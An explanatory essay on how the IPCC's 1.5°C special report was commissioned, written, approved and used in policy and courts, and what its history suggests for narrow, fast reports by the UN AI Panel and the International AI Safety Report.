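# IPCC special reports as a model for targeted assessments of AI

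## How the 1.5°C report was requested and written

The Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C (SR15) is a review of climate research that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approved in October 2018. Governments requested it, with a deadline, when they adopted the Paris Agreement. People who design assessments of artificial intelligence look to SR15 because it answered one question from a very large field in under three years, well before the IPCC finished its next survey of the whole field. Two bodies now have to decide how much effort to put into such reports. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI and has short Key Updates between its full editions. The UN AI Panel, a group of 40 experts serving under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, may issue thematic briefs on single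 subjects.

### What the IPCC publishes

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments, but volunteer scientists write its reports, assessing published research rather than doing new research. The reports should be "policy relevant, but not policy prescriptive", in the wording of IISD's *48th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-48)* (2018), a day-by-day record of the meeting that approved SR15. Authors may tell governments what would follow from a choice, but not which choice to make. Of the IPCC's three working groups, the first covers the physical science, the second covers impacts and adaptation, and the third covers mitigation (ways to cut emissions).

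The IPCC's main product is the assessment report, a comprehensive review that appears every five to seven years as three working group volumes and a synthesis. These reports have become very long. The physical science volume alone grew from around 400 pages in 1990 to over 1,500 in 2021, according to Jasmine Livingston's *Reports*, a book chapter on how the IPCC produces its texts. A special report covers a single topic that member governments consider pressing, and usually appears between two assessment reports. Livingston counts 14 up to 2023, on subjects such as aviation, carbon storage and extreme weather.

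Special reports go through much the same procedure as full IPCC assessment reports: experts draft an outline, governments approve it, authors write, outsiders review two drafts, and governments meet to approve the result. Special reports differ in that they cover a narrower topic and are often closer to a political decision. Livingston gives the example of the 2000 report on land use, which a body of the UN climate treaty commissioned while countries were arguing over how forests should count under the Kyoto Protocol.

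The last step, government approval, gives IPCC summaries their standing. Government delegates go through each report's opening summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, and try to agree on every sentence. Delegates can press for different wording or emphasis, but the authors have the final say on whether a statement may go in. Governments only "accept" the long chapters that follow, which means they take them as a balanced view of the subject without going over the wording. A government can also approve a summary without agreeing with all of it. In 2018 the United States put on record that its approval of the SR15 summary did not imply endorsement of all the key messages.

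### From the small islands to the Paris decision

IISD traces the 1.5°C figure to research that the Alliance of Small Island States commissioned in 2008. At the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, heads of government reached an understanding that warming should stay below 2°C. Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015) recounts that small island states and the least developed countries believed a limit of 1.5°C was essential for their survival, and that the understanding included a later review to examine their concerns. In Cancun a year later, the parties to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the treaty under which governments negotiate climate policy, formally adopted the 2°C goal and the review, in which all parties would have to discuss the 1.5°C limit.

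The scientific half of that review was the Structured Expert Dialogue, a series of meetings between June 2013 and February 2015 at which government delegates questioned experts directly. *A new science-policy interface* (2016), by Andreas Fischlin, an IPCC vice-chair who co-facilitated the dialogue, reports that it involved 73 experts and 60 presentations over 11 days of meetings, with guiding questions sent out beforehand. The organisers wanted presentations to fill only a third of the time. Presentations took longer than that, but still less time than discussion. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) records about 260 questions from delegates and over 330 answers, and 30 of the experts came from the IPCC.

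The IPCC's speakers were cautious, though, about the islands' question of how impacts at 1.5°C would differ from those at 2°C. For her doctoral thesis, *Climate Science for Policy?*, Livingston (2018) went through 34 hours of recordings from the dialogue. When delegates pressed for a comparison, the speakers stressed the lack of evidence, avoided predictions and in some cases passed the question to other experts. The published research did not yet distinguish the impacts of the two levels of warming well enough for them to say more.

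In the last of their ten closing messages, the co-facilitators conceded that the science on 1.5°C was "less robust" but still urged governments to push the limit as low as possible. This was coherent, since one can favour the safer limit before knowing exactly how much safer it is, but the two limits still had to be compared.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, with a goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts towards 1.5°C. The request to the IPCC is in the accompanying decision, 1/CP.21, which is printed in full in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016). In paragraph 21, governments invited the IPCC to provide a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming and on the related emission pathways, the courses that global emissions could take over time. They chose 2018 because, under paragraph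 20, they would hold a "facilitative dialogue" that year to take stock of their collective efforts and to inform their next national pledges.

Paragraph 17 gets less attention, but it is useful to anyone drafting a similar request. In it, governments noted that their existing pledges would lead to 55 gigatonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2030, and that staying below 2°C meant cutting this to 40. For 1.5°C they gave no figure, only "a level to be identified in the special report". The IPCC therefore had a topic, a deadline, an emissions level to identify, and a meeting at which governments would use the answer.

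This reversed the usual order, and the people involved knew it. Florin Vladu of the UNFCCC secretariat presented the background to the IPCC's planning meeting in *The IPCC Special Report on [1.5 °C]* (2016), and his last slide ended with "From science informs policy to policy directs scientific focus".

### Scope, authors and drafts

The IPCC accepted the invitation at its session in Nairobi on 11–13 April 2016, but made the report much broader than the one the Paris decision had described. According to the project's web page, IPCC's *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*, member governments decided that the report should also consider sustainable development, the fight against poverty and ways to strengthen the world's response to climate change. The official wording closely follows Article 2 of the Paris Agreement. There was a good case for the addition, because a pathway to 1.5°C requires land, energy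 and public money, and a poor country's government will want to know how it would affect food prices and access to electricity before committing to it. IISD reports that some delegations warned repeatedly of such trade-offs.

A scoping meeting followed in Geneva on 15–18 August 2016, after interested parties had answered a questionnaire. Eco-Business reported in *IPCC special report to scrutinise 'feasibility' of 1.5C climate goal* that Hoesung Lee, the IPCC's chair, told participants that all the replies raised the notion of feasibility. Elena Manaenkova of the World Meteorological Organization pointed out there that the word does not appear in the Paris texts, but said the request was really about feasibility.

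The planners also decided that all three working groups would write the report together, which the IPCC had never done before. The question largely required this, because comparing 1.5°C with 2°C means knowing how the climate differs between them, what damage the difference does and what it takes to stay at the lower level, and no single working group covers all of that. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, co-chair of the physical science group, told Forecast in *Episode 27* (2018) that the scoping meeting was also a chance "to question" how the previous assessment report had framed the subject. Authors told Livingston, for her thesis, that settling differences between disciplines was a barrier, but that overcoming it was useful. The physical science group's support unit handled the logistics for everyone.

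Governments adopted the outline in Bangkok on 20 October 2016, before anyone had assessed the literature, and set a page limit for each chapter. The IPCC's *Outline of the Special report on the impacts of global warming* (2016) gives 15 pages to framing, 40 to emission pathways, 60 to impacts, 50 to the global response and 20 to sustainable development and poverty. The last two chapters make up 70 of the 185 chapter pages, so more than a third of the planned text went to topics the Paris invitation had not named. With the summary, boxes and frequently asked questions, the total was to be "up to 225" pages, but the published edition has 616. Some of the excess is reference lists, a glossary and other annexes, but the summary for policymakers also grew, from a planned 10 pages to 22.

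The IPCC issued its call for authors on 31 October 2016. The *Preface* to the report records 541 nominations, from which the working groups' elected bureaux chose 74 lead authors and 17 review editors, who check that authors deal properly with comments. The project's web page lists 86 people chosen from 560 nominations, which may be an earlier count. Chapter teams then brought in 133 contributing authors to provide particular text or data. The lead authors met four times, in Brazil, the United Kingdom, Sweden and Botswana. The IPCC put 2 million US dollars into the report, and various countries covered further costs.

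| Step | Date | Months after the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris invitation | 12 December 2015 | 0 |
| Acceptance in Nairobi | 11–13 April 2016 | 4 |
| Scoping meeting | 15–18 August 2016 | 8 |
| Governments adopt the outline | 20 October 2016 | 10 |
| Author nominations close | 11 December 2016 | 12 |
| Experts review the first draft | 31 July – 24 September 2017 | 20–21 |
| Experts and governments review the second draft | 8 January – 25 February 2018 | 25–26 |
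| Cut-off for new literature | 15 May 2018 | 29 |
| Final draft for governments | 4 June 2018 | 30 |
| Approval in Incheon | 1–6 October 2018 | 34 |

The report was approved just under 34 months after the IPCC was invited to write it, and just under 30 months after the IPCC accepted. The IPCC spent the first year deciding what to write and finding authors. IISD counts only 18 months between the lead authors' first meeting and the finished report, whereas writing and reviewing an IPCC report takes three to four years, according to Livingston's thesis. The IPCC saved that time by compressing the drafting, but kept both rounds of review. Across the drafts, 796 expert reviewers and 65 governments sent in 42,001 comments. Authors have to answer every comment in writing, an average of nearly 570 for each of the 74 authors.

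The approval session in Incheon, South Korea, drew more than 500 participants from over 130 countries. The authors had revised the summary in response to over 3,600 government comments, and delegates received the new version only the day before the meeting. Saudi Arabia, supported by six other countries, complained that its work on the earlier draft had been wasted. The longest dispute, over whether the summary should mention the Paris Agreement, ran through the last night. The co-chairs ended it by invoking the rules for cases where consensus fails, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt had their reservations entered in the meeting's record.

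### A question that came before its literature

The hardest problem in making SR15 was that little of the research it needed existed when the report was requested. In 2015 very few modelled scenarios showed 1.5°C as achievable, and few studies compared its impacts with those of 2°C. The IPCC does no research of its own, so it could decline the request, report that the answers were unknown, or try to get others to find them. It chose the last option and, Livingston writes, issued a series of calls to researchers for new studies that SR15 could include. The report could use only papers that journals had accepted by 15 May 2018.

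The scale of researchers' response surprised the authors, who had worried about having too little to draw on. The finished report cites more than 6,000 articles, old and new. The cut-off for new papers fell eleven weeks after the second review closed and only twenty days before the final government draft, which left little time to absorb the latest ones.

Gaps in the literature remained, and they became a political issue in Incheon. Saudi Arabia asked for a paragraph about them in the introduction. The European Union replied that such a general qualifier would be unusual, and Saint Lucia pointed to the 6,000 studies. Delegates agreed to state that each section of the summary identifies the knowledge gaps in the underlying chapters. Tanzania, Mali, Zambia and Nicaragua, which had no wish to weaken the report, wanted drought included in a paragraph on the effects of half a degree of warming.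 An author explained that the report had not assessed changes in drought, because there was too little research on that increment.

*Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) draws on documents and interviews with SR15 authors. Livingston's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the study, lists ten interviewees, whom she interviewed between January and July 2018, while the report was still in progress. The request had caught many scientists unprepared. Before Paris, they had tended to regard 1.5°C as unrealistic and a distraction from the debate about 2°C, and some authors later found that scepticism embarrassing. Livingston and Rummukainen argue that 1.5°C got its scientific meaning through political negotiation, and that the IPCC organised research as well as assessing it.

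The ten interviewees are a small and unbalanced sample. Half of them worked on the chapter on emission pathways and none on the chapter on sustainable development. Many authors declined to discuss a report they were still writing, and those who agreed were mostly senior men. The interviews are good evidence that some of them were surprised, but much weaker evidence of how common that surprise was among the 91 authors and editors.

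A second study, *Making policy-relevant knowledge in the IPCC Special Report on 1.5 degrees* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2023), examined written review comments on the summary for policymakers. It sorted the arguments by three qualities that an assessment needs: salience (whether it addresses what users need to know), credibility (whether the science is sound) and legitimacy (whether the process is fair to differing views and interests). Disputes over scope, framing, communication and evidence shaped the summary's content. The report's authors and reviewers focused mainly on salience and credibility, and the study concludes that this may have come at the expense of legitimacy.

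The effects of a narrow mandate and a thin literature are easiest to see in the report's treatment of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, which means growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. The technology was only at the demonstration stage, yet most of the modelled pathways to 1.5°C relied on it heavily. *Boundary Work and Interpretations in the IPCC Review Process* (Hansson and colleagues, 2021) examines all 717 review comments that mentioned it in the summary and two chapters, together with the report authors' replies. The authors were often accommodating and said they had added caveats in many places, though the study did not check whether they had. But many reviewers objected more fundamentally that the draft treated an unproven technology as workable on a gigantic scale, and the authors tended to deflect this objection. They replied that conflicts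 over land were outside the report's scope and would have to wait for another special report in 2019. They also regretted that the chapter on pathways could not compare the technology with restoring forests and soils, which hardly featured in the modelling literature. When a reviewer asked for a sharper statement of the limits on large-scale use, they refused because it "would be perceived as policy prescriptive and judgmental".

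Hansson and colleagues think the report's authors were partly responsible for what it overlooked. The commission contributed, because governments asked about pathways to 1.5°C and the available pathways came from one family of computer models, which had the same gaps. But the outline was explicitly "indicative", so authors had some freedom in deciding which literature counted, and reviewers had pointed them to peer-reviewed papers that questioned the models' assumptions.

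## What the 1.5°C report changed in policy

Governments had asked what half a degree of warming would mean, and the authors of SR15 answered with pairs of figures that anyone could compare. The IPCC's summary for policymakers includes these:

| | At 1.5°C | At 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| Further decline in coral reefs | 70–90% | more than 99% |
| Arctic summers without sea ice | one per century | at least one per decade |
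| Insect species that lose over half their climatic range | 6% | 18% |
| Fall in global carbon dioxide emissions, 2010–2030 | about 45% | about 25% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero | around 2050 | around 2070 |

The two emissions figures come from modelled pathways. In those for 1.5°C, warming exceeds the limit by less than 0.1°C or not at all. The results vary considerably, with the middle half showing cuts of between 40% and 60% by 2030. Net zero means people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they emit.

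These emissions figures influenced policy more than the figures on harm. A legislator who accepts a general warning still has to decide how much to cut, from what starting point and by when. SR15 answered all three questions with figures that officials can check against each year's emissions. But the figures are global, so someone has to convert them into a target for one country or company.

### Katowice and Bonn

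The first official reception of SR15 was poor. At the UN climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, two months after the IPCC approved the report, most countries that spoke wanted to "welcome" it. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only "note" it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP24* (2018). A State Department spokesman said in Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement". The Saudi negotiator Ayman Shasly told Carbon Brief that it had scientific gaps, much as his country had argued in Incheon. Countries vulnerable to climate change rejected "note" and invoked a rule that postponed the matter until the following June.

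The conference's final decision, in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019), was a compromise. Governments thanked the IPCC, welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited one another to use the information in it. According to C2ES's *Outcomes of the U.N. Climate Change Conference in Katowice*, negotiators removed a passage summarising the findings. In the same decision, governments closed the dialogue for which they had wanted the report by 2018. They took note of the dialogue's outcome and invited one another to consider it when preparing their next pledges.

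Delegates took up the postponed item in Bonn in June 2019 and ended with five short paragraphs of draft conclusions. In that text, UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), they thanked the IPCC again, said the report reflected the best available science and declared their work on the item complete. IISD's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019) records that they never discussed the findings in substance. Many delegates joined campaigners in protesting that "Science is not negotiable". The French research institute IDDRI reports that Saudi Arabia and Iran worked to keep the text procedural and free of any link to the pledges due in 2020.

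UN climate decisions need consensus, so their wording goes only as far as the least willing governments will accept. The four governments that objected evidently thought the choice of verb mattered, which is some evidence that the report carried weight. Still, the body that commissioned SR15 drew no conclusion from it at the time.

### The UK's net-zero law

Official documents show how the report influenced a statute in the United Kingdom. The Climate Change Act 2008 required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80% below their 1990 level, a target set with 2°C in mind. Ministers may change that figure when there have been significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy.

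A week after SR15 came out, the UK's business and energy department and the Scottish and Welsh governments wrote to the independent Committee on Climate Change to ask when the UK should reach net zero and whether this was the right time to set such a target (BEIS, 2018). The committee took particular account of SR15, according to LSE, and on 2 May 2019 it recommended a law requiring net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. On 26 June a minister signed *The Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order 2019*, which replaced "80%" in the Act with "100%" and cited significant developments in scientific knowledge as grounds. This amendment required a specific figure, which a general warning could not have provided.

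The committee and ministers still had to convert the global pathways into a UK target. In SR15's pathways, carbon dioxide reaches net zero around 2050, and Physics World gives about 2070 for the other greenhouse gases. The UK target requires net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, so it is stricter than the global average.

UK ministers had decided to reconsider their 2050 emissions target before SR15 was published, but waited for the report before requesting advice from the Committee on Climate Change. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Climate Change Act 2008 (2050 Target Amendment) Order* (2019) says that the department requested this advice "in response to" SR15, and calls the advice the "immediate trigger" for the law. But the minister's letter mentions that she had announced the request in April, six months before the report was published. The committee's *CCC to advise Government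 on UK's long-term emissions targets* (2018) confirms this, and adds that the government had planned to ask once SR15 was out.

The government also faced pressure from climate protests. Wilkinson, writing in the Law Gazette, lists them alongside SR15 and the committee's advice in the lead-up to the new target, and Physics World describes school strikes and more than a thousand arrests at Extinction Rebellion protests in London. The government might have adopted net zero without SR15, and it might even have had legal grounds to do so, since the Paris Agreement was itself a development in international law. But the documents show that SR15 determined when the government asked for advice, and that ministers relied on new science to justify the change.

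### Glasgow, protesters and the courts

SR15's figures did enter a UN climate decision three years after Katowice, when the parties to the Paris Agreement adopted the Glasgow Climate Pact in November 2021 (decision 1/CMA.3 in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting*). The parties recognised that the impacts of climate change would be much lower at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts towards the lower limit. They stated that this requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around mid-century.

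That paragraph names no source, but the percentage, baseline and dates come from SR15, and the IPCC did not publish its next full assessment of emission pathways until the following April. All four governments that had refused to welcome the report were parties to the Glasgow decision, although the United States had changed presidents in between. SR15 describes emissions falling by "about 45%" in model pathways and gives a range around that number. The Glasgow decision omitted the range and presented the cut as a requirement.

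Protesters used the report more directly. When Greta Thunberg appeared before the US Congress in September 2019, she submitted SR15 as her testimony and asked members to listen to the scientists instead of to her. SR15 did not start the movement, since she had begun her school strike in August 2018, before the report came out, but it gave protesters an authority to cite and a date to campaign on.

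The conversion from a global figure proved harder to defend in court. In May 2021 a district court in The Hague drew on SR15's pathways when it ordered the oil company Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% by 2030, compared with 2019. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but said it could not derive a percentage for one company from a global figure.

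In its July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations under international law, the International Court of Justice treated IPCC reports as the best available science and described 1.5°C as the agreed primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. It based that description on decisions governments had taken since Paris, including the one in Glasgow. SR15 therefore influenced this point indirectly, through text that governments had negotiated.

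In 2026 the 1.5°C goal has more legal force than it had in 2015, but it is almost physically out of reach. The World Meteorological Organization put 2024 at about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels. The limit refers to a long-term average, so one year does not breach it, but the UN Environment Programme expected in November 2025 that the average would very likely pass 1.5°C within a decade. SR15 estimated that, from the start of 2018, the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and keep a two-in-three chance of staying below 1.5°C. At the rate of the time, 42 billion tonnes a year, emissions would use up nine-tenths of that by the end of 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, and uncertainty about the climate's response alone could raise or lower it by 400 billion tonnes. Still, few people now discuss 1.5°C without discussing how to return to it after an overshoot.

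### Whether the influence can be shown

Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, objects to a familiar account in which each of its assessments led to a political result: the first, in 1990, to the UN climate convention, the second to the Kyoto Protocol, and so on up to the fifth and the Paris Agreement. She argues that these one-way causal links are claimed rather than shown, and that the claim is part of the organisation's image of itself. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist take up her objection in De Pryck and Hulme's *Part V* (2022), the closing part of a book about the IPCC. They argue that science and policy shape each other throughout, and reject the model behind the familiar account, in which scientists first establish the facts and politicians then act on them.

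Lidskog and Sundqvist also report an older argument on the other side. Shardul Agrawala held in 1998 that neither the convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without the IPCC. He saw indirect evidence of its influence in the many lobby groups, funded by the fossil fuel industry, that searched its reports for weaknesses. The quarrel in Katowice is also indirect evidence, since it shows that opponents feared the report would have an effect, but they may have been wrong.

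SR15 fits the simple model even less well than the big assessments, because the 1.5°C goal came before the science and so can't be credited to the report. De Pryck's objection is weakest against the Glasgow figures, because they match the report's and no later IPCC assessment of pathways was available. The timing and legal grounds of the UK law partly answer the objection. Neither case shows that emissions fell because of the report, which would be much harder to establish.

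The 2000 report on land use was also commissioned, but it turned out very differently. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 let rich countries count carbon absorbed by forests towards their targets, but left key terms undefined. The United States and several other industrial countries wanted flexible definitions, while the European Union and many developing countries wanted strict ones. The IPCC received the request in June 1998 and delivered the report in May 2000. Because a definition could change how much a country had to cut its emissions, government delegates tried at every stage to steer the text towards their own positions. All sides complained that the report prescribed policy, and the approval session was nearly as contentious as the treaty talks.

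The land-use report helped establish forests as a scientifically respectable way of meeting targets, but it did not end the dispute. Climate talks in The Hague collapsed that November, with forests among the main points of contention, and governments settled the rules through political bargaining in 2001. Both reports answered questions that governments had been unable to settle among themselves. But SR15 concerned a goal that governments had already written into a treaty, and its findings did not assign any country a share of the effort. The land-use report dealt with definitions whose value to each negotiator was easy to calculate.

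### Deadlines and untested technology

Journalists presented 2030 as 12 years away, counting from 2018. Some coverage stayed close to the findings, such as an AFP story carried by the news agency BSS, which explained that emissions had to fall by nearly half within 12 years to hold warming to 1.5°C. Scientific American's article from Katowice said emissions needed to "plateau within 12 years to avoid the worst effects", which is much less than SR15's pathways require and implies a sharper threshold. The slogan "12 years left" did not mention emissions.

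SR15 describes risks that increase with the amount of warming, with no cutoff after which it is too late to act. It projected that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the same rate. Maxwell Boykoff and Olivia Pearman's *Now or Never* (2019) examines how media coverage of the report shaped the deadlines for action. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), a commentary by Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues, argues that the IPCC should take responsibility for its report and openly challenge the deadline. The commentary gives reasons for concern but does not measure how the public responded. The concern is reasonable, because people who believe in a cutoff may conclude, once it has passed, that action is pointless or that the scientists were wrong.

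A second side effect concerns carbon removal. All of SR15's pathways that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot remove between 100 and 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air over the century. Lidskog and Sundqvist argue that when the IPCC includes untested technologies in so many pathways, readers will think it advocates them.

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) described the mechanism a few months before SR15 appeared. In 2007 experts met to choose a standard set of pathways for climate research. The lowest candidate came from a single modelling group and relied on a massive expansion of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage. Some participants argued that leaving it out would itself be policy prescriptive, because it would remove that future from consideration. A committee therefore checked the pathway's logic and calculations, and modelling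 groups replicated it four times, each time relying on the same technology. The pathway passed these checks, which could establish only that the models were consistent, not that the technology would work at that scale or that people would accept it.

The charge that SR15 recommended carbon removal is overstated. Its summary warns that large-scale removal faces many constraints, and that some pathways use bioenergy with carbon capture to remove up to 8 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2050, above the potential of 5 billion estimated in recent research. Other pathways avoid that technology completely, but every modelled pathway to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot uses some form of carbon removal. Lidskog and Sundqvist want the IPCC to assess which pathways are feasible, including the social changes they would need, and to advise governments openly. To do so, the IPCC would have to abandon its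 rule against prescribing policy, which it adopted in 1990 because its representatives believed that its scientific credibility depended on the rule.

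## Whether AI bodies should issue narrow, fast reports

The IPCC wrote SR15 because governments asked for it. The UN AI Panel may also write short reports on single subjects, but governments have not given themselves a formal way to request one. Many people who want faster reports on AI are not asking for reports that answer a specific question.

### What the two AI bodies may publish

The UN General Assembly set up the UN AI Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It asked the panel for one annual summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". Read literally, this makes the briefs part of the annual report, but the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel describes them as separate publications on topics that its members choose.

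The resolution contains no procedure for requesting a brief. Governments can still ask for one when the panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly, up to twice a year, or at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting where the panel presents its report. The panel's members are free to ignore these requests. The Assembly could add a procedure in 2027, when it may revisit the panel's terms of reference.

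The International AI Safety Report has no UN mandate. The United Kingdom commissioned it while hosting the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD back it. It emphasizes risks. Since March 2026 Bengio has also co-chaired the UN AI Panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

### Who wants shorter reports

The best-known argument for speed is *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), which announced the AI Safety Report's first Key Update and explained why it could not wait for the next full edition. Since the start of that year, the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. Between January and August, the length of software and research tasks they could complete with a 50% success rate had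 grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Models have since far exceeded those figures, which tends to support the argument. But the argument is for more frequent reports rather than narrower ones, and the update itself covered new capabilities in general and their implications for several kinds of risk.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) proposed that the UN run a slow, broad process while scientists lead a separate, faster report on advanced AI. A similar division now exists, although the UN AI Panel reports every year and so is hardly slow. The faster report in the proposal is narrower in scope, but it still covers the whole field of advanced AI.

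*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General convened in 2023, recommended in September 2024 that a scientific panel produce three kinds of report. The first was an annual survey of the field. The second was a quarterly digest on areas where AI could help meet the UN's development goals, which would have been narrow but issued on a fixed schedule. The third was ad hoc reports on emerging issues, which would have responded to events, in particular new risks or serious gaps in governance. The General Assembly kept the annual report and replaced the other two with thematic briefs, without saying what should prompt one.

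*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) was written while governments were still negotiating the resolution. It would let either a council of 40 member states or the panel's central committee of experts request an ad hoc report from one of four expert working groups. The chair of the working group would decide whether to write it. These reports would be "timely and targeted" and take less than the six months allowed for the group's regular reports. The paper discusses the IPCC's voting rules rather than its special reports, but its proposal is the one that most resembles the Paris request, because governments could ask for a report and scientists could decline to write it.

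### The IPCC's own decision in 2024

The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that commentators often compare the UN AI Panel with the IPCC. But the IPCC has considered relying on special reports and decided against it.

In 2013 the Insurance Journal reported that many scientists and governments, including the United States, already wanted the IPCC to produce more short reports on specialist subjects. "A blockbuster every six years is no longer really helpful," said Myles Allen, an Oxford climate scientist. In its next cycle the IPCC published three special reports as well as the full assessment. Its review of that cycle praised the work but noted the strain on authors and support staff, and warned governments to choose the number of reports carefully.

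Governments met in Istanbul in January 2024 to plan the following cycle. Many of them wanted results in time for the global stocktake, the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris Agreement, which next concludes in 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, an account of the meeting, a planning group offered them three options: a "light" cycle, a "classical" one and a "special report gallery" with no working group reports at all. The group also rated each option against a list of criteria:

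| | Light | Classical | Special report gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special reports | 1 | Up to 2 | About 4 |
| Available for the 2028 stocktake | 1 special report | 2 special reports | 2 special reports |
| Integration across working groups | Somewhat constrained | Yes | Yes |
| Time for significant new literature | Somewhat constrained | Yes | Yes |
| Time to engage underrepresented communities | No | Yes | Yes |
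| Undue stress on authors and support staff | Medium | Low | Low |
| Number of topics | Somewhat constrained | Large | Somewhat constrained |
| Comprehensive assessment of the literature | Somewhat constrained | Yes | Highly constrained |

The gallery option covered the literature worst, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it offered the stocktake no more than the classical option did. The IPCC expected to finish only two special reports in time, even with no working group reports to write.

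The gallery found little support (Bose, 2024, *IPCC's 7th assessment cycle must not compromise science, say developing countries*). After "fraught deliberations" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024, *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024*), governments chose the usual full assessment and a single special report, on cities, which they had already agreed to in 2016. They could not agree whether to speed up the working group reports for the stocktake. Soon after his election as IPCC chair in 2023, Jim Skea had said "over my dead body will we see lots and lots of special reports", because he thought they drained time and resources from the main assessment.

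Several scientists who had written for the IPCC disagreed. Lisa Schipper accepted that special reports take time and energy from authors and support staff, but said a series of them would have given governments a continuous supply of evidence. Instead, she said, governments would now put off paying attention until 2029. Céline Guivarch valued special reports because they are faster and cross the boundaries between working groups. Friederike Otto objected to the alternative, new working group reports. She expected them, especially those on physical science and mitigation, to add little and to keep the best scientists from more pressing research.

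### Why a narrow subject saves little time

Narrowing a report's topic may not make it much faster to produce. The planning group estimated that a working group report takes four years and a special report three to three and a half. In the previous cycle, the three special reports ran to 600–900 pages each, and the working group reports to 2,000–3,000. A special report is therefore about a third as long but takes at least three-quarters of the time, because it still has to pass every stage of review and government approval, as SR15 did.

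In Istanbul, governments asked the working groups' co-chairs what it would take to finish the full assessment sooner. According to Bose, the co-chairs said it would mean less time to nominate authors and for new research to appear, no extra expert meetings, about half as many chapters, and six weeks for government review instead of eight. Only the cut in chapters would save time by covering less. The other changes would give people less time to contribute, which developing countries objected to. South Africa pointed out that some developing countries have only one or two people to coordinate a review.

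An AI body that wants a report within three months therefore has to decide which steps to shorten or drop, and who loses a say. It also has a tighter deadline than the IPCC, because both AI bodies publish a broad report about once a year. An IPCC special report that takes three years can still be useful when the next full assessment is five years away, but a targeted AI report that takes nine months may as well be a chapter in the next edition.

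### Workload, coverage and prescription

Workload is the objection best supported by experience, but it depends on whether targeted reports replace other work or add to it. The planning group rated stress as "low" for the gallery option, the same as for the classical option, because the special reports would have replaced the working group volumes. The strain in the previous cycle came from producing both.

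The UN AI Panel plans to publish both regular assessments and thematic briefs after its first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel's 40 members have other jobs, and the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to find staff support within existing resources. Morse and colleagues foresaw the problem of workload and wanted each working group to have 15 to 20 outside experts, so that the committee drafting the annual report would not have to write everything else too. The resolution lets the panel set up working groups and consult outsiders informally, so it could adopt part of this approach.

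A second worry is that narrow reports leave things out. In Istanbul, Egypt said that a special report aimed at the stocktake might give governments incomplete information (Bose 2024, *IPCC's 7th assessment cycle to deliver product on adaptation*). This is a good reason to keep the broad assessment, but a weaker reason not to add narrow reports, because readers can look up the rest in the broad one. Even so, a narrow question can exclude alternatives that readers need to compare, as when SR15 could not weigh carbon capture against restoring forests.

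Someone also has to choose the topic of a narrow report. Governments had suggested 28 topics for special reports, but in Istanbul they could not agree on a new one. Some wanted a report on tipping points, others on adaptation or on the losses that poor countries suffer from climate change. India and the United States both said that the working group reports could cover these topics. The UN AI Panel avoids this deadlock by choosing its own topics, but it may choose ones that no government is about to act on.

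India also objected that a report written for the stocktake could become policy prescriptive. The risk is real because governments find reports most useful when they are closest to a decision. Skea told Carbon Brief that many governments did not want a special report on tipping points because it would give them yet another reason to act urgently when they wanted guidance on how to act.

The wording of the commissioner's question can affect whether a report compares options or recommends one. The Advisory Body suggested that a scientific panel could contribute to the debate over open and closed AI systems, which is roughly about whether developers release their models for others to run and modify. If governments asked whether to restrict open models, the panel would have to make a recommendation. They could instead ask how open and closed models differ in the misuse they allow and in what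 they offer countries that cannot afford to build their own. SR15 answered this kind of question by comparing two options and leaving the choice to governments.

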